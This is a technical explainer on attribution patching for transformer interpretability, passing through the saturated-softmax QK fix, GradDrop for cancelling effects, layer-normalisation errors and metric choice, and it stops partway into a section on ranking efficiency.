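An implementation needs more care with rounding, especially in the saturated heads that the method is meant to correct. If a key's log-odds are 20, its weight is about 0.000000002 below 1, and standard 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1. Then 1 − *p* would be zero, and the log-odds computed from the stored weight would be infinite. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by working with logarithms and calculating the log-odds of the highest-scoring key directly from the scores. A patch that lowers that key's score by 20 then correctly brings its weight down to 0.5.

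The key algorithm takes about as much compute as the query fix, and no more than the attention calculation in a forward pass. A forward pass also includes the MLP layers, so correcting all the queries and keys in the model takes less than two forward passes. Plain attribution patching takes another four, so the total is less than six, regardless of the number of heads. Kramár and colleagues recommend the fix for attention components, both for single prompt pairs and for averages over many pairs.

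The fix requires the gradients for all the attention weights. Storing them takes a lot of memory on long prompts, unless a program calculates the corrected estimates layer by layer during the backward pass.

### What the fix leaves linear

A head's output is a weighted average of the values followed by a matrix multiplication, so it is linear in the attention weights when the values are fixed. The QK fix therefore captures the change in the patched head's output exactly. It still relies on a linear approximation for later layer normalisations, attention layers and MLP layers, and for any nonlinearity in the metric.

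This approximation may have to cover a larger change than before. In the three-key example, the head's attention barely moves in the plain estimate, but nearly all of it moves in the corrected calculation. The head's output can then change substantially, and the slopes in later layers may not stay constant over a change that large. The remaining error is likely to be smaller for a head near the end of the model, where fewer nonlinear steps follow.

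*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) uses nearly the same calculation to score edges between token positions, such as the edge from a key at one position to the head's output at a later one. Each edge's score is the change in the head's output when the corrupted key is put in and the softmax is recomputed, multiplied by the gradient at that output. Because the output is linear in the attention weights, this gives the same number as multiplying the changes in those weights by their gradients. Adding the scores for all the edges from one key gives the QK fix's estimate for that key.

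Haklay and colleagues use the corrupted query to compute only one key's score at a time, while Kramár and colleagues use it to compute all the scores together. If the corrupted query raises every score by the same amount, changing them all together leaves the attention weights the same, but changing only one score would alter the weights.

Haklay and colleagues' method found smaller circuits on GPT-2 small than an older edge method that combines all token positions. The two methods differ in how they treat positions as well as in how they handle the softmax, so the exact softmax may have contributed little to the improvement.

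### Values and head outputs

Patching a value leaves the attention weights of its own head unchanged. If the head gives a token a weight of 0.6, any change to that token's value changes the weighted average by 0.6 times as much. The gradient therefore gives the exact change in the head's output, and the softmax doesn't need to be recomputed.

A small attention weight also makes the estimated effect of patching a value small, but the true effect is small too. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.001, replacing the token's value has almost no effect on the head's output. Replacing its key can have a large effect, because the new key may greatly increase that weight.

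A head's output comes after the softmax, and adding it to the residual stream is linear, so there is no nonlinear first step to correct. The same is true of MLP neurons scored after their nonlinear activation function.

Values, head outputs and neurons can still affect the metric through saturated attention in a later layer. Suppose a head in layer 3 writes information that a head in layer 5 uses to compute a key, and the clean attention weight on that key is 0.999. Patching the layer 3 head's output could lower the attention score by 10 and the weight by 0.956. The backward pass uses the softmax's slope at the clean weight, 0.000999, so it estimates a drop in weight of only 0.010. The QK fix corrects the estimate for patching the key directly, but not the estimate for patching the layer 3 head's output.

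Kramár and colleagues describe a version of the fix for scoring an edge from an earlier component into a key or query. It calculates how much the earlier component changes the attention scores, recomputes the softmax, and then uses the gradients with respect to the attention weights to estimate the edge's effect. For edges into MLP neurons, they propose a similar correction that approximates the neuron's input linearly and then applies the nonlinear function exactly.

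The fix takes much more compute for edges because each earlier component changes the scores differently and needs its own softmax calculation. By the paper's formula, the part of the computation that compares pairs of components would take about 7.5 times as many multiplications for edges into queries and keys in GPT-2 small on a 14-token prompt, and about 107 times as many on a 1,024-token prompt.

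Zhang and Wang argue that fixes such as AtP* are incomplete because most of attribution patching's error comes from the network after the patched component. They tested this on the inputs to MLP neurons by comparing the curvature of each neuron's nonlinear function with the curvature of the metric through the whole network. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times greater across three model families, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected.

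This result is less informative about queries and keys, which the test did not include. The QK fix also recomputes the softmax exactly, while the correction that failed in the test used only the curvature at the starting point. In the 0.999 example, the softmax alone makes the estimate 96 times too small. But Zhang and Wang's objection applies to the layer 3 head whose effect passes through saturated attention in layer 5, because the error in that head's estimate arises entirely downstream.

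## How can opposing effects make an important component look unimportant?

Attribution patching can also underestimate an important component even when no attention head in later layers is saturated. A component may raise the metric by one route through the later layers and lower it by another. If the two effects nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating one of them can bring the estimate for the whole component close to zero. Kramár and colleagues identify this cancellation as another common cause of false negatives and propose a correction called GradDrop.

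### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a component changes what it adds to the residual stream. This change affects the logits directly, without passing through another layer, and indirectly, by changing the inputs and therefore the outputs of later layers.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the direct effect as the change in the model's output when the component takes its patched value and every other component keeps its clean value. Kramár and colleagues treat the remainder as the indirect effect, so

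> total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

Activation patching measures a component's total effect. Calculating the direct effect takes much less compute, because the logits are linear in each component's output if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. A researcher can multiply the change in the component's output by the unembedding matrix without running the model again. Only components at the last token position directly affect the next-token prediction, because information from any other position has to pass through a later attention head to reach the last position.

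### Compensation by later layers

McGrath and colleagues measured how the rest of a model responds when one layer's output changes. They gave a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token, they replaced a layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts, then measured the change in each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

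The later layers partly offset the patch in two ways. When a patch stopped an attention layer from raising the answer's logit, a later attention layer often raised it more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after such a patch. These responses were strongest for patches in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a direct effect of −10 would come with an indirect effect of about +7, for a total of about −3.

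At layer 23, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the response came from MLP layers. The slope was below one at every layer past the 13th, so on average the compensation reduced the total effect without removing it.

Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when a researcher disables the name mover heads. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But compensation also developed in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout.

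Layers also oppose each other when nothing is patched. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the strength of the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. Patching away part of a layer's output should therefore also remove part of the next layer's opposition to it.

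This is indirect evidence of cancellation, because two layers can write opposing vectors without having opposing effects on a particular metric. The pattern is also absent from GPT-2, even though GPT-2 has backup heads, so the two kinds of compensation may have different causes. Both studies mainly measured whole layers, and the balance could be quite different for a single head or neuron.

### How a small error becomes a large one

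Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a true total of 0.5. The direct effect passes through only the final normalisation and the metric, so its estimate is usually close. The indirect effect also passes through the softmaxes and neurons of later layers, where the linear approximation is less reliable. If attribution patching overestimates the magnitude of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, it estimates the total as 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

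The damage depends on how much of the direct effect the later layers offset. With the same direct effect of +5 and the same 10% error:

| Share offset | True total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.25 | −0.23 |

At 70% cancellation, the typical figure for the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, the estimate is 23% too low, which would hardly affect a ranking. At 95%, the estimate has the wrong sign but nearly the right size, and a ranking by size ignores the sign. A serious false negative therefore requires both near-complete cancellation and an error within a narrow range. At 90% cancellation, the estimate is at least ten times too small only if the error is between 10% and about 12%.

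Any one component is unlikely to meet both conditions. But even a small model has hundreds of thousands of neurons to score on a short prompt, so a few may well meet both.

Cancellation causes no error if the later layers respond linearly. The gradient captures both effects exactly, so the estimate equals the total effect, however small.

### GradDrop

GradDrop interrupts the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time in the backward pass. A layer here means an attention layer together with its MLP layer. The procedure for a model with *L* layers is:

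1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts as in plain attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer and run the backward pass from the metric, but set the gradient on that layer's output to zero. The gradient still flows down the residual stream past the layer, but none of it flows through the layer.
3. Use the resulting gradients to estimate the effect of every component.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other layers.
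5. For each component, add up the absolute values of its *L* estimates and divide by *L* − 1.

Setting the gradient to zero at a layer affects the estimate in the same way as holding that layer's output at its clean value. If that layer caused the compensation, the new estimate shows only the direct effect.

The divisor is *L* − 1 because one of the *L* estimates is always zero. When the procedure blocks the component's own layer, the component has no route to the output. Dividing by *L* would therefore lower the score of every component, including those with only a direct effect.

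In the example, suppose the model has 24 layers and a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking the component's own layer gives an estimate of 0. Blocking the layer that compensates gives 5, and blocking any of the other 22 layers leaves the estimate at 0.05. The score is

> (22 × 0.05 + 5) / 23 ≈ 0.27

The component now scores about five times higher than under plain attribution patching, so verification will reach it sooner. The score is still only a little over half the true effect of 0.5, and GradDrop isn't designed to bring it closer. GradDrop adds an estimate that the 10% error in the indirect effect cannot affect, but it doesn't correct the error itself, and the added estimate counts for less as the number of layers grows. In a 48-layer model, the same component would score only 0.16.

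Components without cancellation keep almost the same score. If a component's effect of 0.5 is entirely direct, 23 of its 24 estimates are 0.5, the other is zero, and the score is 0.5. If the effect passes entirely through one later layer, blocking that layer makes a second estimate zero, and the score falls to 0.48.

### Why GradDrop seldom adds errors

A correction like this could create new false negatives by lowering other scores, or false positives by raising too many. Kramár and colleagues split the gradient into paths to argue that both are unlikely.

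Each path from a component to the output passes through some of the later layers and skips the rest along the residual stream. The direct path skips them all. The backward pass adds the slopes of all the paths, so the plain estimate is the sum of one contribution from each path. Blocking a layer removes the contributions of the paths through it and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose only *K* later layers matter for a component. Blocking any layer that doesn't matter leaves the estimate as it was, apart from the component's own layer. The GradDrop score is therefore at least

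> (*L* − *K* − 1) / (*L* − 1) × | plain estimate |

If five of 24 layers matter, the score can't fall below 78% of the plain estimate. The bound is exact but useful only if *K* is small. To support that assumption, Kramár and colleagues rely on earlier research on residual networks, which found that most effects are approximately independent of most layers.

A score can rise much only if the paths oppose each other strongly. In the same model, tripling the plain estimate would require path contributions whose sizes add up to more than ten times that estimate. Kramár and colleagues consider this possible but generally unlikely. Their view is more plausible when the compensation is moderate than when it is extreme. If one later layer offset 70% of a direct effect of 5, the sizes would add up to 5.7 times the total, and GradDrop would raise an exact estimate of 1.5 only to 1.65. If the layer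 offset 99.8%, GradDrop would raise an exact estimate of 0.01 to 0.23. This false positive would add one forward pass to verification.

The argument that GradDrop reliably repairs cancellation has a weaker step. It assumes that if the indirect effect is large, blocking single layers will change the estimate by a large amount in total. This must be true when each indirect path passes through only one later layer, but not when paths pass through several. For example, a component with a direct effect of +5 might have these estimated indirect contributions:

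- −4.95 through layer 15 alone
- −4.95 through layer 18 alone
- +4.95 through layer 15 and then layer 18

The total is 0.05. Blocking layer 15 removes its own contribution and the joint contribution, which cancel each other, so the estimate stays at 0.05. The same happens when we block layer 18, and the GradDrop score is also 0.05.

Kramár and colleagues call such cases "possible but intuitively unlikely". The contributions in this example would arise if layer 18 compensated mainly when layer 15 did not, and backup heads suggest that models do contain such redundancy. However, McGrath and colleagues saw only one later attention layer respond strongly in their example prompts, although many MLP layers responded. The path argument cannot establish how often such cases occur. Kramár and colleagues rely instead on their experiments, in which GradDrop consistently reduced the number of false negatives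 or left it unchanged.

### Evidence from neurons

The most specific evidence comes from the neurons of Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. Kramár and colleagues compared each neuron's ranks by true and estimated effect, and found that GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. To check whether cancellation had caused these false negatives, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above 1, such as the ratio of 10 in the worked example, means that the indirect effect offset most of the direct effect.

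The three most significant false negatives that GradDrop repaired had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among all neurons with a direct effect.

The ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 fit the explanation well. If the direct and total effects had the same sign, later layers offset 81% and 92% of the direct effect in these neurons, and overestimating the indirect effect by about 23% and 9%, respectively, would have brought the estimated total effect to zero. Such strong cancellation was not typical, since the median shows that at least half of the neurons with a direct effect had a larger total effect than direct effect.

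A ratio of 0 means that the neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why attribution patching missed it, but cancellation among indirect effects can. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 5 through layer 10 and lowers it by 4.5 through layer 15, and attribution patching estimates the first effect correctly but the second as −4.95. The plain estimate is again 0.05. Blocking layer 10 changes the estimate to −4.95, blocking layer 15 changes it to 5, and the GradDrop score in a 24-layer model is 0.48.

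The path sum supports this reading. GradDrop can raise a score far above the plain estimate only if blocking some layer makes the estimate larger, which requires the paths through that layer to oppose the rest. The third neuron's estimate must therefore have involved some cancellation. The definition of the problem should cover any paths with opposing effects, not just direct and indirect ones.

Three neurons on one prompt pair can't show how common the problem is, especially since Kramár and colleagues picked them because GradDrop had helped.

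Zhang and Wang object that AtP* leaves downstream errors in place. This objection only partly applies to GradDrop, which acts on the later layers but doesn't change their slopes or measure their curvature.

### Compensation that activation patching also misses

GradDrop is meant to rank components by total effect, but the total effect can itself understate a component's role. If later layers fully compensate for a patch, activation patching correctly measures an effect of zero, even though the component contributed to the output in the clean run. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that a small effect under ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

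Kramár and colleagues expect GradDrop to help somewhat here too, because one of its estimates leaves out the layer that compensates. The component then gets a higher score than its total effect warrants, but verification uses activation patching, so it would remove the component again. Researchers who want components with large direct effects can compute those effects for every component without attribution patching, but they would miss any component that contributes only through others, including every component at positions before the last token.

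### Cost and averaging over prompts

GradDrop needs no more forward passes than plain attribution patching, but it needs *L* more backward passes. Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results reduces this to (*L* + 1) / 2. Blocking a layer doesn't change the gradients above it, so each pass can start from that layer instead of from the output.

With this reduction, the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL require 24.5 backward passes, or about as much compute as 49 forward passes, on top of the four for plain attribution patching. The extra compute depends on the model's depth and not on the number of components, so it is tiny compared with what patching every neuron would take. It can be wasted if a prompt pair has no false negatives of this kind.

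Averaging over many prompt pairs often makes GradDrop unnecessary. Near-complete cancellation depends on the exact sizes of the opposing effects, which vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose a component's true effect is 0.5 on each of ten prompt pairs, and its estimate is 0.05 on one pair and 0.5 on the other nine. The mean of the absolute estimates is 0.455, so the component keeps its place in the ranking. Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on 120 indirect object identification pairs and on 100 pairs that call for "a" or "an". It helped less than it did on single pairs, and they recommend it only for single pairs.

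This reasoning depends on the errors varying between prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that attribution patching often misestimates a component in the same direction across prompts from one task, so averaging leaves some of the error in place. If a component's opposing effects and the error in its estimate were similar on every prompt, all ten estimates could be near 0.05. A recurring error alone would not be enough, because it would also have to nearly cancel the true effect each time. But averaging is less likely to solve the problem when the prompts are very similar.

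Kramár and colleagues also leave GradDrop out when they score edges. Scoring edges gives opposing routes out of a component separate scores, so a researcher can see both, and GradDrop's extra backward passes would multiply an already large amount of computation.

### AtP*

AtP* is attribution patching with both the QK fix and GradDrop. It applies GradDrop to the corrected estimates for queries and keys and to the ordinary estimates for all other components:

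```
total = 0 for every component

for each layer l:
    grads = backward(metric, with gradient on output of l set to 0)
    for each component n:
        if n is a query or key:
            estimate = sum(weight_changes[n] * grads[attention weights])
        else:
            estimate = sum(activation_change[n] * grads[n])
        total[n] += abs(estimate)

score[n] = total[n] / (L - 1)
```

The changes in activations and attention weights do not depend on which layer the procedure blocks, so AtP* computes them once and repeats only the backward pass and the multiplications.

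## When do layer normalisation, large patches and the choice of metric spoil the estimate?

AtP* recomputes the attention softmax and interrupts cancellation, but still treats every other step between a component and the metric as linear. Layer normalisation is one of those steps, and it can reverse the sign of the estimate when a patch replaces most of the residual stream. Researchers can avoid much of this error by patching smaller components. They can also improve the estimate by scoring a component after its nonlinear function instead of before, or by choosing a metric that doesn't saturate.

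### Why normalisation misleads the gradient

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that only the division is nonlinear and that the other steps can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Once the mean is zero, the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length, so the division gives every vector the same length. A vector and its double therefore produce the same output.

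The metric therefore has zero slope along the vector's own direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to the current activation. The estimate equals the gradient times the new activation minus the gradient times the current one, and the second product is zero. The estimate thus includes the effect of adding the new activation but not the effect of removing the current one.

Suppose the metric is *w* · *x* / |*x*|, with *w* = (3, 1). The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 1). The patch lowers the metric from 3 to 1, so the true effect is −2. The gradient at the clean activation is (0, 1). Its first component is zero because a small step along the first axis changes only the length of *x*, which doesn't affect the metric. The change in activation is (−1, 1), so the estimate is +1. The estimate includes the 1 added by the new direction but omits the 3 lost from the old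 one.

The gradient is exactly perpendicular to the activation only where the activation affects the metric entirely through one normalisation, as the residual stream does just before the final normalisation. Earlier layers take a normalised copy of the stream as input but add their output to the unnormalised stream. Doubling the stream at layer 5 would leave that layer's output the same, but that output would be a smaller share of the sum, which could change the metric.

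Nanda expected estimates for the residual stream near the final layer to be almost perfect, because few nonlinear steps remain after it, but found that layer normalisation ruined them. He expects much less trouble from small patches. If a change is perpendicular to the stream, the gradient treats normalisation as division by a constant, which is nearly correct when the change is small because the stream's length barely changes. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.04.

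### Freezing the denominator

Nanda suggests correcting the estimate by treating the denominator as a constant in the backward pass only. In the example, the gradient becomes *w* divided by the clean length, or (3, 1), and the estimate is −3 + 1 = −2, which is exact.

It is exact only because the two activations have the same length. If the corrupted activation is (0, 2), normalisation removes the extra length and the true effect is still −2, but the frozen estimate is −3 + 2 = −1. Freezing can also make a good estimate worse:

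| Patched activation | True effect | Plain estimate | Frozen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| (0, 2) | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | +3 |

In the third row, the patch changes only a small part of the activation. The plain estimate is close, but the frozen estimate has the wrong sign because it includes the full loss from shrinking the first coordinate. Normalisation makes up for most of that loss by rescaling the vector.

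Kramár and colleagues compared the two versions on a toy model consisting of a single normalisation, and measured error as the distance between the estimated and true output vectors. Freezing is exact when the clean and patched activations have equal lengths. By their formulas, it also gives the smaller error when the angle between the activations is more than 60 degrees and the patched activation is at most twice as long as the clean one. When the activations are close together, freezing usually increases the error. They conclude that freezing would probably help with patches to the residual stream but not with the heads and neurons they studied, though they did not test this on a real model. Some later methods freeze normalisation and also change the backward pass in other ways.

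Nanda considers freezing the normalisation scale principled only if the model doesn't use normalisation to compute anything, and he left open whether models do. Baroni and colleagues give an example in GPT-2 medium, whose last MLP layer has "confidence neurons" that affect all the logits about equally. Replacing the activation of each of the three neurons they studied with its average changed the model's loss, but had no effect in a version of the model without the nonlinear division. The neurons must therefore work by changing the scale of the final normalisation, so an estimate that freezes this scale would give them almost no importance.

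They also measured the effect of freezing the scale for single attention heads. In GPT-2 small, they subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream and calculated the change in the correct token's logit, both with the scale updated and with it frozen. Over 1,000 sequences, the average error from freezing was 49% of the average direct effect, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%. This error is surprisingly large, given that head outputs are small compared with the whole stream.

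This may be partly because the test measured a single logit. Suppose the other components give a token a logit of 15, and removing a head shortens the stream by 2%. Layer normalisation then scales the stream back up, which raises the logit by about 0.3. That could easily be as large as the head's own contribution. The same rescaling would raise a logit difference of 3.5 by only 0.07. The test also removed each head's output completely, whereas activation patching replaces it with the output from a similar prompt, which usually changes the stream's length less. The 49% figure is therefore not a good guide to the error in a typical patching experiment.

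### Small and large patches

Nanda compared estimated and true effects on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The estimates were bad for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer. They were good for the outputs of the attention layers, the other MLP layers and individual heads, and for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside the heads.

The estimates are accurate for most whole layers, which suggests that a patch doesn't have to be confined to one head or neuron. Because of normalisation, accuracy depends on the size of the change relative to the rest of the stream. A layer's output in the middle of the model is one of many contributions. Near the input, the stream contains little except the token vector and the first layer's output, so patching either one changes most of it. Nanda gives a second reason for the poor estimate at the first MLP layer,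 which in GPT-2 small seems to work largely as an extension of the token vectors. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so the points between two token vectors may have no meaning in the model, and the gradient at one vector would then be a poor guide to the model's behaviour at the other.

Splitting the heads by token position made little difference, because each head in this task acts mainly at one position. Despite the errors in the residual stream estimates, Nanda could see from them roughly which layers and positions mattered. He judged accuracy from scatter plots for one task in one small model, so these results are only a rough guide to how large a patch can be before the estimate becomes inaccurate.

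Accurate estimates for small components don't guarantee an accurate total. Suppose ten components each contribute (0.1, 0) to the clean stream and (0, 0.1) to the corrupted stream, so that the streams are (1, 0) and (0, 1) as before. Patching one component gives (0.9, 0.1), the third row of the table, where the estimate of +0.10 is close to the true effect of +0.09. Patching the whole stream makes all ten changes at once, and the true effect is −2, although the ten estimates add up to +1. Patching one component alone raises the metric slightly because the other nine preserve most of the original direction. The metric falls only when enough components change together.

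Large patches can also change several interacting features at once. For example, if the metric is *a* × *b*, both features are 0 in the corrupted run, and one patch to the residual stream restores both, activation patching measures the effect but attribution patching estimates zero. Nanda's argument that the two methods mostly fail in the same cases is therefore less convincing for patches to the whole stream. Even without such interactions, the error from curvature grows faster than the size of the patch.

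Attribution patching is least accurate on the residual stream, which also has the fewest sites to patch. A 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL gives 4,800 residual stream patches, one for each layer and position, compared with about 31 million neuron patches. At ten forward passes a second, activation patching can test all 4,800 in eight minutes. Kramár and colleagues did not test attribution patching on whole layers or groups of layers, and they advise using activation patching for these. On a 1,000-token prompt, the same sweep would take 80 minutes for each prompt pair. When a sweep is this long, they suggest patching groups of components together before testing any of them individually.

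### A test without normalisation

Baroni and colleagues tested directly whether normalisation causes the bad residual stream estimates. They removed the nonlinear part of layer normalisation from GPT-2 small by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed number. Removing every normalisation at once would have broken the model, so they removed them one by one and fine-tuned the model a little after each. The final model's loss on the fine-tuning text was only 0.067 higher than that of a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation.

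They then compared activation patching with attribution patching in the original model, the control and the model without normalisation. They used 480 indirect object identification prompts and patched clean residual stream activations into corrupted runs before each layer. The estimates were about as accurate without normalisation as with it, but they should have been much better without it if normalisation were the main problem. Averaged over the layers, the total error was 0.026 higher without normalisation than in the control, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

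Baroni and colleagues conclude that the limits of attribution patching probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer. Their result is good evidence that correcting normalisation alone would not make the residual stream estimates accurate. It is weaker evidence that normalisation causes little error in the original model, because removing normalisation also changed the model. Without normalisation, a residual stream vector with a larger norm produces larger attention scores and larger inputs to the neurons, so the softmax and the neurons may have become harder to approximate.

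The test also left out the residual stream just before the final normalisation, where the geometric argument is strongest. Removing the division there would make the estimate of a logit difference exact. Each patch in the test was instead applied before a complete layer, so at least one softmax and one set of neurons always came between the patch and the metric. Nobody in this exchange has run the more direct experiment of freezing the denominators in an ordinary model and comparing the residual stream estimates with the true effects.

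### Before or after the activation function

Kramár and colleagues score MLP neurons by their outputs because estimates from the inputs can be much less accurate. GPT-2's neurons use a function called GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Suppose a neuron's input is −3 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted prompt. Its output rises by about 1.96, so if the metric has a slope of 1 with respect to that output, the estimated effect is +1.96. An estimate from the input instead multiplies the input's change of 5 by GELU's slope at −3, which is about −0.012. The result is −0.06, which is about 33 times too small and has the wrong sign.

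If we exchange the prompts, the input falls from 2 to −3. The slope at 2 is 1.09, so the estimate from the input is −5.4, compared with −1.96 from the output. Scoring the input can therefore produce false negatives for neurons that the corrupted prompt switches on and overestimates for neurons that it switches off.

The choice is less simple for attention, because patching a score before the softmax alters all the weights at that position, while patching a weight after it leaves the others unchanged. Nanda notes that patching a weight suits attribution patching well, since its immediate effect is to scale a value vector, which is linear. But the weights then no longer sum to one. If a patch lowers a weight from 0.9 to 0.2, the total falls to 0.3, and the head's whole output shrinks. This could mislead a researcher if later layers rely on the head's average output. Nanda suggests rescaling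 the weights after the patch as a possible remedy.

Nanda also expects better estimates for components close to the metric, because fewer nonlinear steps follow them. Instead of coming from the model's output, the metric could be one neuron's activation or a head's attention to a particular token, which would bring it closer to earlier components. In a model with 100 or more layers, he suggests first understanding a component near the output, then using its activation as the metric for the layers before it. He describes these expectations as speculation with limited evidence.

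### Logit difference, log probability and probability

The softmax that produces the model's output probabilities can saturate in the same way as the softmax in an attention head. Suppose two tokens have almost all the probability, the model gives the right one 0.99 on the clean prompt, and a patch lowers the logit difference between them by 8. If the logit difference itself responds linearly to the patch, the common metrics give:

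| Metric | Clean value | Patched value | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4.60 | −3.40 | −8.00 | −8.00 |
| Log probability | −0.01 | −3.44 | −3.43 | −0.08 |
| Probability | 0.99 | 0.03 | −0.96 | −0.08 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0 | 3.35 | +3.35 | 0 |

The log probability of the correct token has a slope of 1 − *p* with respect to the logit difference. This slope is only 0.01 at the clean run, so the estimate is 43 times too small. The slope of the probability is *p*(1 − *p*), which makes its estimate 12 times too small.

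These errors are less harmful than saturation in an attention head, because the small slope affects every component equally. On this prompt, each log probability estimate is 0.01 times the corresponding logit difference estimate, so the ranking is the same, but the true effects can still rank differently. A patch that raised the logit difference by 8 would get an estimate of the same size, 0.08, but its true effect would be only 0.01 because the log probability can't rise above zero. Verification would remove such false positives.

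Averaging over prompts also distorts the estimate. The slope of the log probability with respect to the token's logit is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, 50 times the slope at 0.99. The average therefore depends mostly on the prompts where the model gave the token a lower probability, even if the components matter just as much on the others.

Nanda recommends the logit difference for tasks with two candidate answers and the log probability or logit of the right token for other tasks. He advises against probability, which can hide partial effects. If a corrupted run gives the right token a probability of 0.0001 and the clean run gives it 0.9, a patch that restores half of the difference in log probability raises the probability to only 0.0095, which restores about 1% of the difference in probability. A single logit has no fixed scale, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged,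 but he considers it acceptable for comparing similar prompts.

The logit difference requires a wrong answer to compare with the correct one. Kramár and colleagues note that this choice may be arbitrary when there are several plausible answers. They use the negative log probability in their main experiments, even though the logit difference might favour attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses the log probability of the correct answer, and it averages gradients over several points because a single gradient near zero would make the score unreliable.

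A metric that compares the right answer with a wrong one can also mix two kinds of effect. Nanda gives the example of patching from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, with the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" as the metric. A patch can raise this metric by bringing in information about the Eiffel Tower or by destroying information about the Colosseum. Since the model seems to look up the two landmarks at different token positions, both positions appear important. The logit difference can't separate these effects, whether the researcher measures them with activation patching or estimates them with attribution patching.

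### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are the same. With activation patching, researchers can use the divergence of the patched output from the clean output as a metric for any task, without choosing a right answer. Attribution patching can't use it for noising. The slope of the divergence with respect to each token's logit is

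> patched probability − clean probability

and at the clean run, where the gradient is taken, the two probabilities are equal. Every slope is zero, so the estimate is zero for every component. In the table above, the true divergence is 3.35.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* uses task-specific metrics for this reason. The problem does not arise in the denoising direction, because the gradient comes from the corrupted run, whose output differs from the clean output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) avoids it in the noising direction by averaging gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where the divergence has a nonzero slope.

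*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this combination as a good match for the way researchers test circuits, since they often judge a circuit by how far its output diverges from the full model's. But a metric that suits the test can also make a circuit look better than it is. In a task where GPT-2 small names the category of an item, Hanna and colleagues used the KL-based scores to find a circuit of up to 2,000 edges that fully reproduced the model's performance. Circuits chosen by activation patching did not perform as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the KL-based circuit may have done so well because it omitted heads that work against the right answer, which a complete account of the model would include.

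### Evidence on metrics and direction

Kramár and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric affects AtP* in Pythia-12B, using one indirect object identification pair and their set of 120 pairs. They plotted estimated ranks against true ranks for the negative log probability, the logit difference and the log-odds of the correct token. The log-odds compare the correct token with all other tokens combined, which avoids both the saturation of the log probability and the need to choose a wrong answer. Kramár and colleagues interpret the plots as some evidence that AtP* is not sensitive to the metric.

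We would expect this if a saturated output scales all the estimates on a prompt by about the same factor. But the result covers only the ranks of the estimates, on one task in one model. The estimates could still be far too small when the metric is a log probability, and Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close they were to the true effects.

The direction of patching mattered more than the metric. Saturation of the log probability is unlikely to explain why AtP* is less accurate for denoising, since the right token usually has a lower probability in the corrupted run, where the slope of its log probability is therefore larger. The denoising plots for the logit difference and the log-odds also looked alike. Kramár and colleagues suggest this is because the model splits most of its probability between two names, which makes the two metrics nearly the same.

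## How well does attribution patching find the components that matter most?

A researcher who verifies the top-ranked components with activation patching needs the important components to be ranked near the top, even if their estimated effects are inaccurate. Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching's ranking by patching every component to get its true effect, then counting the forward passes each method would have needed to reach the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed fewer than any gradient-free method they compared it with. Adding the QK fix and GradDrop helped it find important components it had ranked too low.

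### The cost of the top components

A method first uses some passes to estimate the components' effects. It then patches components one at a time, in decreasing order of estimated effect, until it has verified all *K* components with the largest true effects. The total number of passes in both steps measures how efficiently the method finds these components. The total would be exactly *K* if the order were perfect and took no compute to produce.

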